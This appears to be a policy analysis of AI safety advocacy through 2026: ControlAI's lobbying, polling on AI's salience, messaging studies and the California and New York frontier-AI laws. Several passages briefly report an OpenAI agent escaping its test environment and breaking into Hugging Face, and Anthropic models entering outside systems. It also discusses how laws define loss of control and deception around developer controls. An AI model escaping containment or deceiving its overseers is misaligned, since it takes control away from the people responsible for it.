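ControlAI, by contrast, asks politicians to support it in public. It began writing to UK parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan, thinks other advocates were wrong to assume that talking about extinction would put politicians off. Staff ask for a meeting, explain the danger bluntly, and ask the politician to sign a statement. Later they ask for a speech, an amendment or a bill.

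*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers the first months of ControlAI's briefings of UK lawmakers. By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had met more than 70 parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By February 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 publicly supported its campaign.

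*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, is the most detailed assessment. Both writers belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The assessment reports 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, including 93 at Westminster, who were split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords. About three staff did the work, and roughly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting.

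In the short statement, signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called extinction risk a global priority. They declare that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and say Britain can manage the risks by delivering on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. They don't endorse a ban, name a bill or promise a vote. The government had promised this regulation five months before ControlAI's first approach, so a Labour MP who signed was asking ministers to do what they had already said they would.

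lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and concludes that it recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of them, with fewer resources. Four of the nine show how loosely recruitment is connected to results.

| Campaign | Support gathered | Time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Two Lords debates and a proposed amendment |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5½ years | No Act |
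| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months | A referendum in 2016 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3½ years | Climate Change Act 2008 |

The 412 MPs who backed The Big Ask had only signed an early day motion, which is little more than a public list of names. But some 200,000 people had written to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations had joined the coalition. Zero Hour asked politicians to support a specific bill, which is harder to agree to, and got nearly twice as many names as ControlAI, but the bill did not become law. The number of voters behind a list of politicians may therefore matter more than the number of politicians on it. ControlAI has some voters behind it, and its UK subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits those emails with only five to ten signatures.

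ControlAI has also used this method in the United States and Canada. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). ControlAI says that in Canada one employee met 34 lawmakers in February 2026, and that the group has testified before two Senate and two House committees. More than 30 Canadian MPs and senators then backed its campaign, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. They went further than the British signatories by calling on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence.

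### Britain still has no AI bill

In July 2024 the new Labour government said in its first King's Speech, which sets out a legislative programme, that it would seek to regulate developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reports that a draft bill expected at the end of 2024 never appeared, and neither did a consultation expected in late 2025. While the government was backing away from its promise, the number of lawmakers asking it to keep that promise rose from 0 to 125.

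Supporters in Parliament then proposed legislation of their own. In March 2026 Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In September Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Burnham's government refused, but it was open to narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

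*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a UK government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. By 2 December 2026, the government had at least decided to seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing dedicated domestic legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

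British procedure explains part of the gap. Ministers control most of the Commons timetable and normally command a majority, so a backbencher's bill rarely passes without their support. ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers and peers, while AI companies have met ministers far more often than it has.

### A caucus in Congress

On 19 November 2026, three members of the US House launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress devoted to the safety and security risks of advanced AI. The co-chairs are George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists 26 other founding members, bringing the total to 29 of the House's 435 members. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, a number that Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers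 launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls notable given the White House's opposition to regulation.

The caucus's members plan to draft and endorse bills, raise public awareness, and connect congressional offices with outside experts. After a serious AI incident, they intend to bring in developers, experts and officials to brief their colleagues. But a caucus is an informal group and can't send a bill to the floor, as committees can. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a proposed select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

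The members also disagree on policy. Whitesides rejects both inaction and a ban on AI, while Greg Casar, another founding member, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning the development of superintelligence. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also founding members, wrote the FRONTIER Act together. Trahan is now revising it so that it wouldn't override stricter state laws, and Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes. Membership shows that a politician takes the subject seriously, but it doesn't reliably predict how they would vote on a particular bill.

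### From access to influence

The argument that access leads to law depends on four claims:

1. Politicians haven't acted largely because nobody has explained the danger to them.
2. Once they understand it, many will say so in public.
3. Those who say so will go on to speak, table amendments and sponsor bills.
4. Enough of this activity will persuade the people who decide what becomes law.

Counts of briefings are weak evidence for any of these, because hearing people out is part of a politician's job. Signatures are better evidence because politicians can refuse to sign, and about half of those ControlAI tried to persuade refused. The signatures also show that talk of extinction isn't disqualifying in Westminster, which many advocates had doubted.

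But signing takes little commitment. In February 2026, 33 MPs signed a motion about chatbots and mental health, not far short of the roughly 46 on ControlAI's list in May. People also sign for their own reasons. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, the peer leading the campaign, says success would mean serious investment in British AI as well as recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. Debates in Parliament don't always put much pressure on ministers either. In the Lords debate of 29 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer described themselves as "no Luddite" and sympathised with the government's wish not to seem to overregulate.

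Some signatories did more than sign. Sobel signed the statement, then proposed an amendment and later a bill. Fellow signatories John McDonnell and Desmond Swayne were among the 11 MPs who co-sponsored the amendment. The third claim therefore holds for a minority of signatories. The fourth has failed so far in Britain, where the government rejected both of Sobel's proposals.

Access can also take the place of action, because a government that grants meetings, debates and a testing institute can point to them when someone asks for a law. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Reuters in August 2026 that ministers would consider legislation if the voluntary arrangements with AI companies stopped protecting the public, IBTimes UK reported. By that reasoning, good work by the institute weakens the case for a law. But it can take years to tell whether a government is stalling or preparing to act.

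ControlAI's defenders can reply that getting politicians' support on record makes it easier for them to act later. When something goes wrong, a politician who signed early already has allies and a draft text, and doesn't have to explain a change of mind. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also entered outside systems. Sobel had brought ControlAI's bill before Parliament by 8 September, and more than 70 MPs and peers backed it within days. Early organising plausibly explains that speed.

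The American evidence gives the reply less support. When ControlAI started in Britain, Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world to have signed a statement on extinction risk, according to lgonza. Despite having signed, he doubted the case for legislation in 2024. In September 2026 he and Obernolte, who had made no such commitment, both signed a letter urging House leaders to take up AI safety legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Both later joined the caucus. Two politicians can't settle the question, but they took the same steps even though only one had made an earlier commitment, and the letter they signed cited the summer's incidents.

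Events also did more than signatures to change Burnham's position. When he took office in July, AI was "largely peripheral" for him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* The same roundup quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who credits the change to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute, in which officials warned that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. The MP Liam Byrne points to another influence, his committee's report, which he says had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

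If Ough is right, civil servants at an institute founded around the time of the Bletchley summit had the most valuable access in Britain. It's hard to say how much advocates contributed to its founding, but they have helped to staff it. The advocates' letter reached Burnham the day before he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He had already promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency, and the letter's warning didn't lead him to introduce the bill his party had promised in 2024.

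## Public attention and public opinion

Most American voters now expect AI to do more harm than good. Someone can hold that opinion and still vote on the price of groceries, so pollsters also try to measure salience, or how much an issue affects people's votes. Willingness to act is different again, since someone who votes on AI may never sign a petition or join a protest. AI is a middling voting issue, and protests against catastrophic risk have so far drawn a few hundred people at a time.

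### What people think

Two-thirds of voters in the November 2026 midterms said AI will do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported from the NBC exit poll. In September, NBC News (2026) surveyed more than 7,000 adults and found that 70 percent were more worried than excited about AI. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI is developing too fast, as Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports a closer split in a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 57 percent said AI is bad for society and 42 percent said it is good.

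These questions measure a general mood, so they don't show how many people fear a catastrophe. A parent worried about chatbots, a programmer worried about work and someone who signed FLI's pause letter can all give the same answer. In October 2025, Gallup asked a question closer to policy and found that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But the question combined two subjects, so a respondent who cared only about data security could agree with it.

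Wording can also change which side has the majority. In May 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) told 1,000 registered voters that data centres power the internet behind remote work, telehealth, streaming and smartphones, then asked about building one in their community; 49 percent were in favour and 40 percent against. The same month, Gallup found about seven in ten Americans opposed to one nearby. The friendly description probably explains most of the difference, though registered voters aren't quite the same population as all adults. Other polls that year found local opposition ranging from 65 percent, in an August survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, to 76 percent, in the exit poll.

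The same description had much less effect in conversation than in a questionnaire. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told focus groups that data centres support services such as GPS and Netflix. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes him recalling that participants asked why more data centres should be built when those services already worked fine.

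### How much it weighed on votes

Estimates of AI's salience in the midterms range from 1 percent to 56 percent. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 percent of voters in the exit poll called AI data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. The combined 56 percent is weak evidence that a majority voted on AI, because about nine in ten voters also called corruption and the cost of living major factors (CBS News, 2026). The CBS and NBC figures are not independent evidence, because both networks took part in the same survey (Wikipedia, *2026 United States elections*).

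Few people pick AI when they have to choose one issue. In an NBC poll in October, 3 percent named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In Buchanan's post-election survey, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. The exit poll also had a question about the most important issue, but AI was not one of the six options. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* lists them, from the economy (39 percent) to crime (3 percent).

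Polls that ask voters to rate each issue separately let them call everything important, while polls that allow only one choice don't distinguish someone who ranks AI second from someone who has never thought about it. A better method is to have people choose repeatedly between a few issues at a time, which produces a full ranking. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) did this in March and placed AI 30th of 40 issues, though it was rising faster than any other. This is probably the fairest summary of AI's salience in the spring, but it predates the summer's security incidents and most of the election campaign.

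Reason argues that the 3 percent figure is more impressive than it looks, because nobody would have given that answer in 2024. It also says that voters dislike data centres mostly for raising electricity prices, and that some of those who named the cost of living were therefore really voting about data centres. The August survey gives this second argument little support, since 28 percent of respondents who explained their opposition in their own words mentioned the environment and only 10 percent mentioned utility costs. Even if Reason is right, those votes were about electricity bills, which have little to do with what the safety movement asks for.

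Attention to an issue also does not reliably translate into votes. In June, 48 percent of registered voters told Narrative Strategies (2026) that they had recently seen, read or heard a lot about AI, against 36 percent for health care costs. But health care ranked above AI as a concern before the election, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

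Voters can care what politicians do about an issue even when it has low salience. The people in Buchanan's survey who barely mentioned AI as a reason for their vote also put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. Legislators may win few votes by acting on such a wish, but openly defying it gives opponents grounds to attack them.

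It is hard to tell whether the issue changed many votes. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which left little to campaign on. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* also supports the idea that both parties' candidates had turned against them. It cites an analysis of candidates' online posts in which comments about data centres went from mostly positive in 2024 to significantly negative in 2026, with Republicans more negative than Democrats. Politicians therefore behaved as though the issue mattered to voters, and their beliefs about voters may affect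 legislation as much as voters' actual priorities do.

### A march and 800 local groups

In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross, London, in the largest protest yet to focus on the risks of AI. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI already does. Each group supplied about half the marchers, so perhaps 150 people came to ask for a pause.

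PauseAI's British branch sees this as growth because a year earlier its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. It estimates that attendance doubles roughly every seven months, and it hopes eventually to bring a million people to Westminster. Starting from 300, that would take almost seven years at the estimated rate. The branch's own scenario reaches a million sooner because it includes a serious but survivable AI disaster that brings people onto the streets.

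Opponents of data centres are already organised on a larger scale. By the spring of 2026, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states were fighting them, more than double the number three months earlier. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In one small Pennsylvania town, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre, and the project did not go ahead. According to Mills, opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them get built. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

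The contrast is real, but it compares different kinds of action. Signing a petition is easier than marching, and FLI's 2023 letter drew far more signatures than the Pennsylvania petition. The campaigns also differ in their chances of winning. A resident who objects to a data centre can go to a council meeting on a known date and see the project fail within months. A marcher in King's Cross wants governments around the world to agree to a halt, which no single official could grant. Someone equally worried about both might therefore reasonably choose the council meeting over the march.

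The turnout figures show that the movement has very few supporters ready to turn up and can't easily threaten a politician who ignores it, but they don't show that people care more about water and noise than about human survival.

### Who caused the shift

Safety campaigners have been warning the public since 2023, and Americans are now worried. But several other events in that period may also have changed opinion, and no study has measured how much the warnings and each of these events contributed.

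Online searches provide little evidence that campaigning had a large effect on public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, and the lawsuit over a chatbot's role in it. Searches show curiosity rather than concern, and people can absorb a warning from the news without looking it up. But if the letters had alerted the public, there should have been more searches than this.

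Worries about AI's effect on work and relationships were widespread before data centres became a national issue. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI and employs two of the paper's writers, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. It found that 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69 percent worried about a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Mills reports that after the 2026 midterms the campaign adviser Andrew Mamo described young union members in Michigan who feared for careers they were just starting.

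Data centres did more to draw public attention to AI, because they gave people something nearby to oppose. Reason described them as practically a non-issue as recently as 2025. Concern about AI's environmental impact also grew over the following year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters' views of data centres were correlated with their views of AI, though distrust of AI could be causing opposition to data centres or the reverse. In the August survey, only 13 percent attributed their opposition to a general distrust of AI and its makers. One of these respondents wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what PauseAI asks for.

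NDTV Profit also connects the growing concern to AI-enabled hacks. The hacks may well have deepened the concern, but they can't have started it, because Blue Rose Research already found AI rising faster than any other issue in March, four months before the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face.

People inside the movement seem to accept that their own warnings were not the main cause. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear of losing their jobs and livelihoods, along with rising local energy prices. He said this even though he had good reason to describe the vote as a response to catastrophic risk.

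Campaigners may still have had an indirect effect. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks that public warnings from AI executives about job losses and other risks reinforced people's anxieties, and the safety movement helped to make such warnings respectable. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their products could cause human extinction. He used the movement's argument as part of a complaint about rich people. On this evidence, safety campaigners contributed somewhat to public unease about AI but had rather little to do with people voting on the issue.

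### Whether extinction is the wrong message

Some advocates think the movement would have more public support if it talked less about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues make the most detailed case, which depends on four claims:

1. Campaigners have put extinction at the centre of what they tell the public.
2. The message doesn't move people, because they avoid it or can't relate to it.
3. Messages about jobs, children and other everyday harms do move people.
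4. Once the public demands action on those harms, governments will adopt measures that reduce catastrophic risks too.

Extinction dominates the movement's best-known public efforts, including the Center for AI Safety's statement and the campaigns of PauseAI and ControlAI. But Encode has campaigned with bereaved parents, and the groups behind SB 53 mostly talked to legislators about disclosure. The extinction message is therefore unlikely to explain whatever those groups failed to get.

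Trippenbach and colleagues use three ideas from psychology to explain why the message wouldn't move people. People avoid reminders of their own death and defend their existing beliefs when they encounter one. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself at an accelerating pace feels unrealistic. They also engage best with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

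Avoidance of death is the weakest of these explanations, because the paper's strongest cases of public engagement are news stories about dead teenagers, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well in its tests. The lack of any personal connection fits the results better. It also explains why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, could move its audience, since according to the paper many people then alive had experienced bombed cities.

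The paper's main evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds placed it fourth.

This method ranks messages well but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is, so the worst of six could still persuade many people. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One badly received message, about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality, lowered the mental health theme's average. Without it, the average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. An unlucky choice of wording could have lowered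 the score for existential risk in the same way. The jobs theme may also be weaker than its score suggests, because people in focus groups cared deeply about employment but rarely saw it as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements, published a stronger test in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to cherry-pick results. Participants could also sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did.

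| Harm | Social Change Lab's mobilisation index, Britain | Place among six themes in Trippenbach and colleagues' test, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 | Not tested |
| Job losses | 58 | 1st |
| Harm to relationships | 38 | Not tested |
| Harm to children | Not tested separately | 2nd |
| Human extinction | 14 | 6th |

Extinction came last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries. This is fairly good evidence that warning of extinction is a poor way to recruit the general public. The studies give less guidance on what to say instead, because Trippenbach and colleagues never tested the environment, the theme that won in Britain, and the jobs theme that won in the United States scored only 58 in Britain.

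An index score of 100 can only be relative to the other harms, because no text persuades everybody, and a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of readers would act. A wide gap in scores can reflect a modest difference in behaviour. Social Change Lab acknowledged in its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back research projects, that messages that work in an experiment might fail to mobilise people outside one.

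Results like these can also go out of date. During the trial, the press reported that people were using the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, and many more participants brought up child safety in the week of heaviest coverage. Both studies took place before the security incidents of summer 2026. If the extinction message fails because people have nothing to connect it to, it should work better as such events accumulate, but nobody has yet published a repeat of either test to check.

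Warnings about AI catastrophe also seem to do little harm to other causes. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about immediate harms. This is evidence against the fear, common among critics in 2023, that talk of extinction would distract the public from present problems. The result is also consistent with the mobilisation studies, because a story can worry people without giving them anything to do.

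There is no good evidence that public concern about losing control of AI has either fallen or risen. Critics of the extinction message sometimes say it is losing ground, citing the Seismic Foundation for a fall in this concern from 67 to 36 percent in two years, even as campaigners talked about the subject more. But Seismic's five-country survey took place in June 2025, so the 67 percent must come from another survey, which may have used a different question or sampled different countries. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite the same research but describe concern as "holding steady" at around 60 percent in various polls, including one by the British government in 2023. Showing a change would require asking comparable samples the same question.

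A message can also fail with the public but succeed with a smaller audience, as the extinction argument did in ControlAI's briefings of British politicians. A group that needs the support of several hundred legislators has no particular reason to choose the theme that does best with the public.

The claim that everyday harms will lead governments to act on catastrophic ones is the least tested part of the case. An obvious objection is that people tend to get what they ask for. Parents who mobilise over chatbots may win age limits, and residents who mobilise over a data centre may win less noise, but neither result makes it harder to build a dangerous model. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, already law, is an example of such a narrow result. Persily argues that courts could use existing liability law to deal with some specific harms from AI, but he considers it inadequate for existential risk.

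Trippenbach and colleagues expect public pressure to produce demand for broader, structural measures. Britain's Online Safety Act offers some support for this view. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped produce a law that went far beyond her case and lets the regulator, Ofcom, extend its codes without new legislation. The government has since moved to cover AI chatbots. But all of this expansion has concerned online harm to users, and none of it has given Ofcom a say over how companies train frontier models.

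The broader route also takes time. Mills reports that Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, told a Newsweek webinar after the midterms that he understood "the idea of starting with kids" but thought events would move too quickly for an issue-by-issue approach. He wants a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them. Such an agency could begin with chatbots for teenagers and later test whether models can help with biological weapons, because both jobs require access to the model and the power to delay its release. An age limit provides neither. Campaigners who mobilise people over everyday harms therefore still have to get those powers into the bill, and the public is unlikely to insist on them.

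## Laws passed and how far they match the demands

By the end of 2026 California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and the European Union had rules of its own. Congress had enacted nothing comparable. Members introduced scores of AI bills and Congress passed almost none, but it passes almost none of its bills on any subject. In the two years to January 2025, members introduced more than 15,000 bills and fewer than 300 became law, or about 2 percent. At that rate 150 AI bills would yield about three laws, with roughly a one in twenty chance of none. The usual odds for a contested new regulation are worse, because many of the bills that pass name post offices or renew existing programmes.

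Counting bills also gives each one the same weight, even though legislators introduce some only to show where they stand, and it misses AI provisions that pass inside a defence bill. In September 2024, Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, the bill the AI safety movement cared about most. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, so a count would make that month look excellent for AI regulation.

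### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, and expensive modifications of those models. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it.

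Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk of such harm was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training and testing.

Under the bill, developers would have judged the risk themselves instead of needing a licence, and the state attorney general could have sued those who judged it badly. A court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care would have considered, among other things, how its protocol compared with those of similar developers, so the standard would have depended partly on industry practice. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have had duties, including checking whether a customer meant to train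 a covered model.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop it and campaigned for it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

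Legislators were far less divided. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante, writing for a European legal database. Wiener had made substantial changes on 15 August in response to industry advice, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury. But another change made the bill stricter by requiring outside audits from 2026, two years earlier than a California State Assembly committee had proposed.

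Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that its focus on the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he didn't rule out a law for California alone. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him, and its president said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

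### What was left in SB 53

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of training compute | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
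| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and don't use or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No requirement |
| Audits | Every year from 2026, by an outside auditor | None, though the framework must describe the use of outside assessors |
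| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Enforcement | Attorney general may seek court orders, and fines of up to 10 percent of training compute costs (30 percent for repeat violations) where a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | Attorney general may seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Liability | Attorney general may also seek damages, including punitive damages | No new liability for harm |

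SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computing power. But under SB 53 a company can be fined for failing to publish a document, even if no one is in danger.

The definition of an incident also changed, though less visibly. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls on it, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls, it materially raises catastrophic risk, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

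In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped, the kind of event that people worried about losing control of AI would want the state to hear about. SB 1047 would plausibly have required OpenAI to report the escape within three days. On a plain reading of SB 53, OpenAI may not have had to report it to California at all, because nobody was hurt.

Under SB 53, a large AI developer can be fined for failing to follow its own safety framework. The large developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, as the law's findings acknowledge, but they could ignore them without breaking any safety law. A company can still rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

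### A remnant or a first step

SB 1047 combined disclosure, the weakest of the movement's demands, with audits and liability. SB 53 goes no further than disclosure. A sceptic can reasonably call it what was left after a defeat, because the companies kept nearly everything they had fought for and the state made compulsory what most of them were already doing. SB 1047's audits would also have begun in January 2026, two years before any American state will now require one, and that delay is a serious loss to someone who expects dangerous systems within years.

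Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, argues that SB 1047's defeat made SB 53 possible. In her account, SB 1047 got legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier models and built both a coalition and a working relationship with Wiener's office. It also got Newsom's attention, which led him to convene the experts whose recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers became the core of SB 53. She adds that Encode negotiated SB 53's coverage of models that companies use internally but haven't released.

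Revanur has a stake in this story, but other records support much of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted leading experts, and SB 53's findings cite the working group's report. The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, though the texts don't show who asked for that clause. SB 1047 had covered internal use more strictly, so anything Encode negotiated restored only part of an earlier provision.

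SB 53 passed its final Senate vote by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost exactly the margin by which SB 1047 had passed. Weakening the bill won over few additional senators, but it did gain the governor's signature. Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't fully explain why he signed SB 53. The new law uses the same computing threshold that he had criticised for ignoring smaller models, confines the main duties to rich companies, and takes no account of whether a system is used in a high-risk setting. The remaining difference is how much the law requires of developers.

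It is harder to settle whether SB 53 would have existed without SB 1047. It might have, since Newsom was willing to regulate AI in other ways, and once companies were publishing safety frameworks, a law requiring them was an easy next step. But nothing in the record suggests that he would have convened experts on frontier models in September 2024 without a frontier-model bill to sign or veto. The best reading is that the movement lost most of what it had asked for in 2024, but its campaign still had considerable influence on the 2025 law.

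The shutdown requirement in the bill Newsom vetoed may yet return in a similar form. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that by September 2026 he was proposing "kill switches" for AI. The summer's escapes probably explain the timing better than anything advocates did, but advocates had given him a worked-out version two years earlier.

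### Three versions of New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act exists in three versions, so its dilution can be measured more precisely. State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the first, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in March 2025. The legislature passed the second, New York State Senate print 6953-B, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December on the understanding that legislators would change it, and in March 2026 she signed the third, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced it.

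| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5 and 15 percent of total training compute costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |
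| Incidents that cause no harm | Reportable if they show an increased risk | Reportable if they show an increased risk | Reportable only in narrow cases of deception |
| Dedicated office that can write rules | No | No | Yes |

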